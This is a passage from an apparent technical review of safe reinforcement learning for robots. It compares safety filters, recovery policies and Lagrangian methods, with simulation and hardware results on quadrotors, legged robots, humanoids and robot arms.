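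The proof requires a deterministic robot and a model that matches it exactly. A gust of wind or a worn gear breaks the equivalence. The lemma also covers only policies that never trigger the filter. After the first intervention, the filtered and unfiltered robots follow different paths. A filtered robot might stay beside a wall and propose the same collision ten times, while an unfiltered one would crash once and end the episode. The average imaginary cost can therefore signal unsafe behaviour by the learner, but it does not predict how many accidents the learner would have without the filter. Sun and colleagues leave the extension to averages for future work. Counts of proposed collisions used to update λ have the same limitation.

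### What S-3PO achieved in simulation

Sun and colleagues tested nine navigation tasks, with two seeds each, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards (circles on the ground) or pillars. The table compares S-3PO with an ordinary learner trained with the same filter and a Lagrangian learner trained without a filter. Filter use is the number of interventions per 100 training steps, and test cost is the average cost per episode without a filter. All figures come from the end of training.

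| Robot and obstacles | Filter use, ordinary learner | Filter use, S-3PO | Test cost, ordinary learner | Test cost, S-3PO | Test cost, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 hazard | 27.1 | 2.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 34.3 | 3.4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 35.2 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Three-link swimmer, 1 hazard | 12.4 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
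| Four-legged Ant, 1 hazard | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Two-legged walker, 1 hazard | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

On the point robot, S-3PO needed about a tenth as many interventions as the ordinary learner, and it usually had a much lower cost without the filter. This supports the idea that a learner can find out about accidents without having them. However, S-3PO earned less reward in most tasks, including about a fifth less in the task with eight pillars.

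The walker is an important exception, because there S-3PO triggered the filter as often as the ordinary learner did, was no safer without the filter, and had twice the cost of the Lagrangian learner.

Sun and colleagues describe S-3PO as having zero training violations. The average cost over training rounds to zero in six of the nine tasks, but on the walker the cost was still 0.27 per episode at the end of training. The filter's guarantee assumes a mobile platform that moves on a plane, can produce any required turn or acceleration, and faces only one critical obstacle at a time. A two-legged robot may not meet these conditions.

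In a test with four hazards, the imaginary cost produced safer policies than a cost based on the size of the filter's correction. The two costs can differ considerably because a small steering correction at high speed may prevent a serious crash, while a large one at low speed may hardly matter.

### Cheaper ways to count blocked danger

S-3PO has to simulate every proposal, but a CBF filter already contains inequalities that separate allowed from forbidden actions, so the learner can check how far its proposal violates them. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) does this for a humanoid. One penalty measures the proposed torques' largest violation of any barrier condition. Another applies when no torque satisfies all the conditions and the filter has to relax one of them. This second penalty captures danger that a penalty on the size of the correction might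 miss, because a filter that relaxes a condition may barely change the action. All the penalties have fixed weights, so the design has no multiplier.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) also penalises each policy's own action for breaking the safety constraints, but it mainly trains the policies to choose the safe actions that were executed. Records in which the filter intervened can be weighted up to six times as heavily as others in training. Here the penalty only makes the policies more precise near the boundary.

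A Lagrangian learner could add any of these measures to its recorded cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) shows how to combine two signals, using a danger score from a vision-language model as the second. In simplified form, its update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η[(J_C − d) + w(z − τ)])

where η is the step size, z is the second signal, τ its reference level and w its weight. If z were the number of proposed collisions in the earlier example, with τ = 1 and w = 0.2, the bracket would be −0.8 + 1.8 = 1. λ would then rise by 0.05 per episode instead of falling by 0.04. The paper doesn't use the second term to count blocked actions, so this remains an untested use of its formula.

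A single λ also applies the same penalty weight in every state, even if the learner acts unsafely in only a few. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) makes λ a function of the state. A person corrects the robot, and the multiplier penalises the policy for straying too far from the person's actions, rather than for incurring a safety cost. The policy may deviate more where those actions vary widely. The method has no intervention data for states that only the learned policy visits.

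### Has anyone measured the multiplier under a filter?

*Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) is the closest recent work. It studies simulated heating control for buildings and calls hidden cost the "filter-masking problem". The method isn't reinforcement learning, because its policy, a small quantum circuit, learns from logged data and a model rather than by trial and error. But it combines a CBF filter with a multiplier that rises when the filter's average correction exceeds a budget. A second layer, the runtime guard, keeps commands close to those in the logs.

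Wang measured the predicted temperature violation before and after these corrections. For a rule-based controller, it fell from 0.736 to 0.302, so the corrections masked more than half of the violation. But for all six learned policies, the violation was larger after the corrections, rising from 0.043 to 0.305 for Wang's main policy. The guard probably contributed, since it changes actions for reasons other than temperature. This increase is a different problem from masking, and detecting it requires both measurements.

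The evidence that the multiplier changed the policy is mixed. Total corrections were 0.261, compared with 0.329 for a version that only imitated logged actions, but almost all of the difference was in the guard's corrections. The CBF corrections, which λ penalised, fell only from 0.140 to 0.138, though they fell much more clearly in a test without the guard. The two versions' training objectives also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

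*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an override with a multiplier λ in a task where a learner chooses how long a controller can wait before its next update. Overriding unsafe choices kept hard violations at zero by design. With the multiplier and no override, the best saved policies had violation rates of 8% on a pendulum and 35% on a quadrotor, while the policies at the end of training had rates of 43% and 59%. The study did not test the two methods together, so it does not show whether the override would push λ towards zero.

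No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked λ with the same filter switched on and off. The effect of hidden cost on λ follows directly from the update rule, but the size of that effect on a working robot is unknown. Measuring it would require little more than logging proposed violations, takeovers and executed violations alongside λ.

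## Does filtering limit the final policy, and can the filter be removed?

A safety filter keeps the learner from trying some actions, so it could slow learning and leave the robot with a worse final policy. Engineers may also want to switch the filter off after training, because it uses computing power and needs a good estimate of the robot's state. Almost none of the learners below use a Lagrange multiplier, so these studies are evidence about filters but not about combining them with Lagrangian methods. One study adds a filter to a Lagrangian learner, but only after training.

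### Why a filter might harm performance

One common worry, which Oh and colleagues describe, is that a policy trained without a filter will keep proposing unsafe actions and cause chattering.

A filter can also leave the robot stuck. If a robot drives straight at a goal behind a round pillar, the filter cancels its forward motion and no sideways motion remains, so the robot stops in front of the pillar. Chen, Mestres and colleagues call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026). They add that CBF filters can cause endless loops and unbounded trajectories, even when the original controller is stable. As a remedy, they tune the controller and the filter together, which removed stable undesired equilibria in numerical tests on linear systems.

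A third problem is that a filter's corrections can push a policy into states that it did not encounter in training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared two filters on a policy that had learned a sorting task from demonstrations. When a person was present, the robot succeeded in 43% of attempts with a CBF filter and in 80% with a filter designed to keep it on its intended path.

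These problems arise when engineers add a filter to a controller that was not designed for it. A learner that trains with the filter in place can adapt to it.

### What Oh and colleagues prove

The theorem applies only to hard limits, where the robot must maximise its expected discounted reward with zero probability of ever entering a failure state.

Let Ω* be the largest safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ turns a proposal a in state s into the executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions:

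1. φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the proposal.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever the proposal is already safe.

The filter therefore intervenes only when an action could take the robot out of Ω*. For a learner that trains behind such a filter, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

- **Safety.** The robot never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learner proposes.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
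- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered environment, then with the same filter it also comes within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The first claim follows by induction, since each episode starts in Ω* and each executed action keeps the robot there. The second claim holds because a fixed filter turns one ordinary learning problem into another. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, must still hold in the new problem.

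For the third claim, the proof compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered environment, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s')] }

and in the original problem, restricted to safe actions, it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] }

The two conditions on the filter ensure that φ(s, a) can be any safe action but never an unsafe one. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same actions. Each equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal.

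Suppose a robot has four actions worth 3, 5, 8 and 9 in total future reward, and the last two are unsafe. If the filter replaces both with the first action, the robot earns 3, 5, 3 and 3 for proposing the four actions. The best proposal earns 5, the same as the best safe action.

The filter blocks the action that earns 9. A Lagrangian learner with a positive budget could sometimes take that action and earn more than any filtered policy. The theorem shows only that the best filtered policy earns as much as any other policy that never fails, which is the right comparison for a hard limit but not for a soft one.

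The optimality argument should also extend to a true pairing of Lagrangian training with a filter, in which the multiplier λ penalizes something other than safety violations, such as energy use. The filter leaves every safe policy available, with its movements and energy use unchanged, so the best safe policy within an energy limit remains available too. Convergence is less certain, because the theorem assumes a fixed reward, and changing λ during training changes the learner's objective. Oh and colleagues do not treat this case.

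### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall.

The task learner was SAC without a Lagrange multiplier. The rollout filter used model predictive shielding with a learned fallback policy. It simulated up to 100 steps and counted a near-stop as safe. The other filter was value-based and used a neural network's estimate of safety. The baselines were SAC without a filter, which ended each episode at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which enforces a cost budget without a multiplier. Each method ran with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

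With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered learners reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster than all the others and ended with a higher return. Oh et al. suggest that unfiltered cars wasted much of their training on wall contacts in Circle, whereas many routes in Goal avoid the obstacles. CPO learned far more slowly. After extra training, its return matched the others on Goal but stayed below that of the rollout-filtered agent on Circle.

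These results suggest that filtering need not slow learning, but they leave out the work of making the filter. The fallback policy trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as were used for Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later task training. A filter can serve many tasks if the robot and its failure conditions stay the same, which spreads that work across them. For the value-based filter, the team also tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations.

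*Learning When to Act* gives another case where an override helped. Its learner tries to leave long gaps between control updates. Disabling both the override and its penalty shortened the average gap from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. Because both were disabled together, the test does not show how much the override contributed by itself.

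### How real filters differ from the perfect one

Most real filters keep the robot within a smaller set than Ω*. For example, a robot 0.5 m wide can pass through the middle of a 1.0 m gap with 0.25 m of clearance on each side. A filter that requires 0.3 m of clearance blocks that route. The learner can then find the best detour, but training can't get it through the gap.

The extra clearance usually covers something the engineer doesn't know exactly. If 0.2 m of the 0.3 m allows for errors in the position estimate, a sensor with half the error reduces the required clearance to 0.2 m. The robot can then pass if it stays within 5 cm of the middle. In this example, the final policy improves with a better sensor but not with a better learning algorithm.

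A CBF filter can also break the second condition, because it slows the robot before it reaches the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the velocity-controlled cart is 20 cm from the wall and its task requires it to get within 1 cm. At 1.0 m/s, this would take 0.19 seconds. The barrier condition increases the time to 1.5 seconds with α = 2, or about 0.33 seconds with α = 10. Any reward for speed is therefore lower, however well the learner adapts.

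The theorem also requires a fixed filter, while designs such as Dyna-SAuR loosen the filter as the model improves. If the clearance drops from 0.3 m to 0.2 m late in training, the filter starts allowing the robot through the gap when the learner has already settled on the detour and may no longer explore enough to find the shorter route. Once the filter stops changing, the convergence argument applies again, provided that the learner still explores.

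Model error can invalidate the safety guarantee. If the filter's model underestimates the robot's width by 10 cm, the filter may allow a collision. An action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in Ω*. If gusts of wind could have any strength, the robot might have no safe state, so the engineer has to assume a maximum wind strength and accept that the guarantee doesn't cover stronger gusts.

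Even with a perfect filter, the theorem guarantees only that a good policy exists and that suitable algorithms converge to it. It does not bound how long convergence takes, and action aliasing can still stall algorithms that rely on the critic's gradient.

### Adding the filter after training

The follow-up paper *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. The paper's method, S2C, first learns a filter, then trains the players with the filter active and keeps it active during play.

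The test was a simulated game in which four-legged Unitree Go2 robots tried to reach a touchdown line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. In the symmetric version both robots attacked, and in the other one attacked while the other defended. Wu and colleagues also trained several learners without a filter, then tested each with and without S2C's filter. The table shows average results over five seeds for S2C, the Lagrangian learner and a learner whose training episodes ended at each violation:

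| Method | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, attack–defence | Safe games, attack–defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

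Adding the filter made the Lagrangian learner much safer in the symmetric game, but the learner still won far less often than S2C. In the attack–defence game, the filter improved safety less and lowered the learner's win rate by 13.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to policies that never learned to work with the filter and so kept triggering it.

The comparison supports training with the filter that the robot will later use. It can't show whether a Lagrangian learner trained behind the filter would do better or worse than S2C, because it didn't include one. S2C's filter was also imperfect, with violations in 10–12% of games, and Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

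### How a policy comes to depend on its filter

The optimality claim holds only if the filter stays on after training. In the example with four actions, if the filter replaces both unsafe actions with the safe action worth 5 instead of the one worth 3, the proposals earn 3, 5, 5 and 5. A policy that always proposes the most dangerous action is then optimal in the filtered environment, but it executes that action once the filter is removed.

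Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured this dependence. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, then tested them with and without the filter. An agent counts as dependent if its performance drops sharply without it. These are the average success rates for PPO with a filter that switches to a backup controller, over ten seeds:

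| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the filter varied by task and random seed, and was more common with PPO than with SAC. In 2D docking, the penalty reduced dependence but did not remove it, and also lowered success with the filter on. In 3D docking, the penalty improved both results. The penalty was fixed at 0.001 per step in both docking tasks, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of other penalty sizes to future work.

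Agents trained with filters that switched to a backup at the last moment generally performed better without the filter than agents trained with filters that made small corrections. Hamilton and colleagues think late switching lets the agent explore more varied states. Small-correction filters may still give smoother motion.

Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no filter were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. If accidents during training do no harm, as in simulation, an engineer who wants a policy that works without a filter may not need one during training either.

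### Penalties, safe resets and a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied three changes to training with a predictive filter. They filtered the learner's actions, subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared correction, and started episodes only from states that the filter could keep safe. For these safe resets, the system draws random starting states until the filter finds a safe plan from one of them. The resets help meet the theorem's assumption that every episode starts in the safe set.

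The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure-eight. The path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. The learner was PPO without a multiplier, with five seeds per method. The maximum return was 250, and the penalties do not count towards the returns below:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps in violation |
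|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

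The study reports jerkiness, the rate at which the motor commands change, instead of a count of corrections. Jerkiness rises when the filter and the policy work against each other.

Training with the filter nearly eliminated violations. The few that remained came from deliberately softening the limits so that the filter could find a solution at every step. The final return was about 2% higher than that of the best policy trained without the filter, a difference well within the spread of the results.

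With filtering and safe resets, the learner reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. Each step took five times as long to compute, though, so reaching 200 took about twice as much computing time. Saving steps matters more than saving computation when training on a physical robot.

In the last four rows, dependence on the filter varies strongly with the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2. With a weight of 10, the average return stayed at 210.7 without the filter, but returns varied much more. Every policy broke the limits when it flew without the filter, even those with good returns, though less often with larger weights.

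Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested only fixed values of this weight, but a Lagrangian learner could in principle find it by raising λ until corrections fall within a budget, much as EGPO does with expert takeovers.

They then flew policies from a second simulation on a real Crazyflie, five times each with the filter on. Out of a possible 375, the average return was 263.5 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty, and 316.1 for the policy with all three changes and a weight of 1. A policy trained without the filter but with a violation penalty of 1 averaged 311.7 and flew more smoothly than the policy with all three changes. In these flights, the three changes therefore had a large benefit over ignoring the limits in training, but only a small one over a simple penalty.

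Model error was a bigger problem here. The filter allowed for a prediction error of 0.0515, but the largest measured error was 0.1267, so its guarantee did not cover the worst cases. During training in the second simulation, which included noise and randomised dynamics, the filtered learners violated constraints in 2.7–11.9% of steps, compared with about 0.2% in the first.

### Running a humanoid without the filter

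*CBF-RL* trains PPO in simulation with a CBF filter and an extra reward term, then runs the policy on the robot without the filter. The extra term has a fixed weight, so the method does not combine the filter with Lagrangian RL.

The filter has a closed-form solution, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step in thousands of parallel simulations. With a = ∇h(q) and b = −αh(q), where q is a simplified state such as the robot's position, a proposed velocity v passes unchanged if a·v ≥ b. Otherwise the filter executes

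v_safe = v + (b − a·v) a/‖a‖²

For the cart 20 cm from the wall, this again gives a limit of 0.4 m/s. *CBF-RL* proves that the error from using this continuous-time formula in a step-by-step simulator shrinks to zero as the time steps get shorter.

The reward term has two parts. One depends on whether the proposal meets the barrier condition, and the other on the size of the correction:

exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

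This second part is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. With σ = 0.5, the cart's proposal of 1.0 m/s scores −0.76. Proposals of 3.0 and 5.0 m/s both score almost exactly −1, so the term gives little guidance to a policy far outside the limit.

An ablation on a simulated navigation task separates the filter from the reward term. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random environments, with and without random disturbances to the robot's motion:

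| Training | Filter on in test | Success | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | Yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and reward term | No | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Reward term only | No | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% | 55.0% |

Once the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. The reward term accounts for most of the policy's ability to work without the filter. Adding the filter to the reward term raised success by 4.1 points with disturbances, but by only 0.8 points without them, which is too little to mean much. The filter's clearer benefit came during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. Switching it off afterwards still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

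The researchers then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, and transferred them to the physical robot without further training. For obstacles, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as cylinders. For stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, chosen to stop the robot from catching its toe. The policies ran without a filter because a humanoid has little time for computation and its sensors are noisy.

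On an obstacle course, the G1 steered away from obstacles even when commanded to move toward them. It then climbed 14 cm wooden steps using only its sense of its own joints and motion. It also climbed rough and smooth concrete stairs outdoors. On 30 cm steps, the policy with both safety components succeeded, while a policy trained without either component clipped a riser and stumbled.

These runs show that a humanoid can keep some of the safe behavior it learned in training without a filter, but they are demonstrations with no failure rates. The hardware comparison also left out a policy trained with the reward term alone, so it doesn't show whether the robot needed the filter in training. S-3PO's tests without a filter also had mixed results. Since *CBF-RL* filtered actions only in simulation, it doesn't protect a robot that is still learning on hardware.

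## What has been measured on physical robots?

A physical robot can run a policy trained in simulation or learn one itself. Testing a simulation-trained policy shows whether it works on a real machine, but not how often the robot would have fallen while learning. The tests on the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Crazyflie quadrotor all used policies trained in simulation. So did the tests of *Agile But Safe* (He and colleagues, 2024), a system for fast legged locomotion that was trained without a Lagrange multiplier. Li and colleagues class it with Recovery RL because it predicts violations and switches to a recovery policy before they happen.

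A few groups have trained physical robots with a second controller in place. Of the systems described below, only the walking robot of Ha and colleagues uses a Lagrange multiplier in its task learner.

### A walking robot with a multiplier

Ha and colleagues trained Minitaur, a 7 kg robot with four legs and eight motors, to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground. Each direction had its own SAC learner, its own data and its own multiplier. The constraint uses a safety margin based on how far the body tilts:

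f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

The average margin must be zero or more. The Lagrange multiplier λ falls while this average is positive and rises while it is negative. A second critic predicts future margins, and λ sets how much these predictions count in the policy update.

The cost is −f and the budget is zero. With a zero budget, λ can usually never fall, but here it can because the margin can be positive or negative. The averaging also makes tilt a soft cost. A robot with no roll has a margin of 10 degrees at a pitch of 5 degrees, and −5 degrees at a pitch of 20 degrees. If it spends half its time at each pitch, the average margin is 2.5 degrees, so λ falls even though the robot is over the limit half the time.

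Only a low-pass filter changes the learner's actions, smoothing all motor commands to reduce wear. The rest of the system keeps training going without human help.

A scheduler keeps the robot inside the training area. Before each episode, it picks the task whose walking direction points towards the centre, so a robot near the front edge practises walking backwards. The robot therefore trains while it returns, whereas the reset policy in *Leave no Trace* needs separate episodes to bring the robot back. The scheduler works only if every task has an opposite and if a half-trained policy already moves the robot a little in the right direction. On Minitaur, policies usually reached that point after 10 to 20 episodes.

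If the robot still approaches the boundary, the system ends the episode early, but the critic counts the reward the robot could have earned by continuing. Otherwise, the critic would learn that walking well towards the edge is as bad as falling.

Ha and colleagues hand-designed a controller that stands the robot back up after a fall. This was fairly easy for such a simple body, and they suggested learning a recovery policy as a next step. Because the controller acts only after a fall, it can't prevent damage from that fall, so the system combines constrained reinforcement learning with recovery only in a weak sense.

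### What the Minitaur trials measured

On a 5 by 2 metre area of flat ground, two of three training runs needed no manual reset. The third needed two, when the robot got stuck in a corner. Each run took about 1.5 hours and 60,000 steps per policy. At the robot's control rate of about 50 steps per second, the two policies together moved the robot for about 40 minutes, so standing up and other pauses probably took more than half the session.

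The robot also learned four skills in one session of 320,000 steps, adding left and right turns. After training, it could turn a full circle on the spot within ten seconds.

Learning to walk in both directions took 5.5 hours on a foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats with crevices that caught the robot's feet. Training on these softer and rougher surfaces needed more human help, with 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the smaller training areas, which suggests that the robot mostly needed help because it ran out of room.

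An earlier SAC system by Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) took two hours to learn one walking policy and needed hundreds of human interventions. That system had no scheduler and updated its policy differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the multiplier's contribution. Manual resets are also a poor measure of falls, because the stand-up controller handles most falls automatically.

Ha and colleagues compared falls with and without the constraint only in simulation, with five seeds. The learner with the multiplier fell about 40 times before it had a successful policy, and SAC without a safety term fell more than 100 times. If the same difference held on the robot, it would prevent about 60 impacts on the motors. It would also save a modest amount of time, about 12 minutes, because each reset takes at least 12 seconds.

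A fixed penalty with the best weight, 1, led to even fewer falls than the multiplier, while a weight of 100 reduced the reward too much. The multiplier's advantage was avoiding the search for the right weight, which on a physical robot would mean repeating the training several times.

### A recovery policy against a Lagrangian learner

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a Lagrangian learner and a learner with a recovery policy on the same physical robot, but they compared the two methods rather than combining them. The robot was the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Its arms are expensive and delicate, and the cables that drive them make its movements imprecise.

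The arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, starting from either of two positions. The policies received only small overhead images, and a neural network detected collisions from the robot's own joint readings. Recovery RL used its model-free recovery policy and no Lagrange multiplier. The baselines were ordinary SAC and the plain Lagrangian learner from the simulations.

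Each method ran three times. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, and it generally had more successes and fewer violations than either baseline. Ordinary SAC never made progress from the harder starting position. In a second task, the arm had to reach a target without entering an invisible forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than both baselines.

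The paper gives no training time and no count of human resets for these trials.

The recovery policy was not active during any of the violations on this robot. The settings don't explain this, because with γ_risk = 0.55 and ε_risk = 0.05, an exact critic would detect an unavoidable collision five steps ahead (0.55⁵ is just above 0.05). Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the critic was the bottleneck. A multiplier based on the same critic would probably not have prevented these collisions either, because the critic estimated little risk for the actions that caused them. A multiplier based on recorded collisions might have helped, but the team did not test one together with the recovery policy.

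### A four-legged robot that rarely fell

Yang and colleagues trained a Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg four-legged robot, using their trigger set and no Lagrange multiplier. The recovery policy was a model predictive controller tuned in simulation. A neural network recovery policy worked less well on the real robot, possibly because it had more parameters to fit to the simulator.

| Task | Starting policy | Training data | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
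|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficient walking | Untrained | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy than a normal trot |
| Catwalk | Untrained | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | Pretrained in simulation | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps in a row instead of two |

The three times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's summary gives 115. The 45-minute figure leaves out automatic repositioning and battery changes, which could account for the 13-minute difference, though Yang and colleagues don't say so. There were fewer than five falls in total either way.

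The low number of falls in the balancing task is weak evidence about the learner, because the recovery controller was in charge for between two thirds and four fifths of the steps. The learner controlled the robot for only about five to nine of the 28 minutes. But in the walking task, the learner was in control almost all the time by the end, and the robot still had not fallen.

No baseline completed its training on the robot. According to Yang and colleagues, most of them could not collect even the ten episodes needed for one policy update without a fall. Recovery RL collected all ten on the catwalk task without falling, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for their own method. This shows that their switching rule interferes much less at the start of training, but not which method would have learned the better gait.

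### How FARL predicts and avoids failures

A person can guide a robot arm through a task by remote control, so an arm can start training with more information than a walking robot. For FARL, the method of Li and colleagues, a person first records three sets of 40 to 80 movements each: demonstrations of the task, recoveries from near-failures, and failures that the robot would be likely to cause by itself. Recording takes 30 to 60 minutes per task.

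The system uses these recordings to train the task policy, the recovery policy and the world model, whose predictions determine when the recovery policy takes over. To look ahead, the world model compresses the current state into a latent state, predicts the next latent state, and decodes it into an ordinary state so that the task policy can choose its next action. The recovery policy and the world model stay fixed while the task policy learns.

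Simulation tests support using both the world model and the trained recovery policy. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with a critic like the one in Recovery RL, failures occurred in more episodes in all four tasks. The increase was 92% in a task with a rolling ball, from 879 episodes to 1,687, but only 14% in a task with a fixed obstacle. Using the world model to plan an escape, instead of calling the trained recovery policy, also led to more failures in every task. It makes sense that looking ahead and practised escapes mattered most in the rolling-ball task, since the ball keeps moving whatever the arm does.

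### What 73.1% fewer failures means

Li and colleagues then trained a physical Franka Panda arm on three tasks, for 50 episodes each. The arm had to push a fragile object to a target behind a wall, push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball to a target on uneven artificial turf. The baseline, Uni-O4, pretrains and fine-tunes its policy in much the same way but has no protection against failures, and neither method uses a Lagrange multiplier.

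FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average. However, the hardware count covers failed state–action pairs, and a single accident can produce several. If one method had ten accidents of ten steps each and another had nine of three steps each, the number of failed pairs would drop by 73%, from 100 to 27, but a person would have to intervene only one time fewer. The actual reduction in accidents may be much larger than in this example, but it can't be determined from the pair count.

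The average returns before and after training were:

| Task | Uni-O4, before | Uni-O4, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a fragile object | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Pushing past a moving obstacle | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Kicking a ball | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

Li and colleagues report that FARL raised performance by 11.3% on average, which matches its average improvement over its own starting policy. Uni-O4 improved by 15.0% by the same calculation. FARL finished ahead in two tasks, but it had also started ahead in both. The trials therefore suggest that the arm can avoid many failures and still learn, but they do not suggest that avoiding failures makes it learn faster.

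The paper compares FARL with PPO-Lagrangian only in simulation. Both methods fine-tuned the same pretrained policy, with three seeds. Across the four tasks, FARL's average returns ranged from 1,227 to 4,594 and PPO-Lagrangian's from 269 to 544. Li and colleagues suspect that the Lagrangian learner's changing objective moved the policy away from what it had learned in pretraining. The comparison gives PPO-Lagrangian's returns but not its failures, so it can't show which method was safer, since a learner that hardly moves would also earn a low return but might never break anything.

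### Six methods on one USB task

The most thorough of these hardware comparisons comes from Shithil and Liu. A Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or touching protected areas of a circuit board. Each of six methods trained three times for three hours, which adds up to 54 hours of robot time. The table gives averages over the three runs, with success measured in 50 attempts after each run:

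| Method | Protection during training | Unsafe events per run | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard system for training real robots | None | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | None | 49 | 61% |
| SAC-C | Penalty in the learner | 37 | 70% |
| "SQRL" | Recovery policy, ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without its uncertainty rule | Recovery policy, new critic | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | Recovery policy, new critic and uncertainty rule | 15 | 83% |

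None of these combines Lagrangian training with a recovery policy or safety filter. The baseline labelled SQRL uses SQRL's type of safety critic but replaces the original filter and multiplier with SEVI's recovery policy. Shithil and Liu describe the penalties in SAC-C as fixed.

As in the simulations, the advantage came from the uncertainty rule, which reduced unsafe events from 32 to 15. The kind of recovery hardly mattered. The rule reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 with a recovery behaviour used after the connector hit something, and from 33 to 15 with one used when the connector was stuck.

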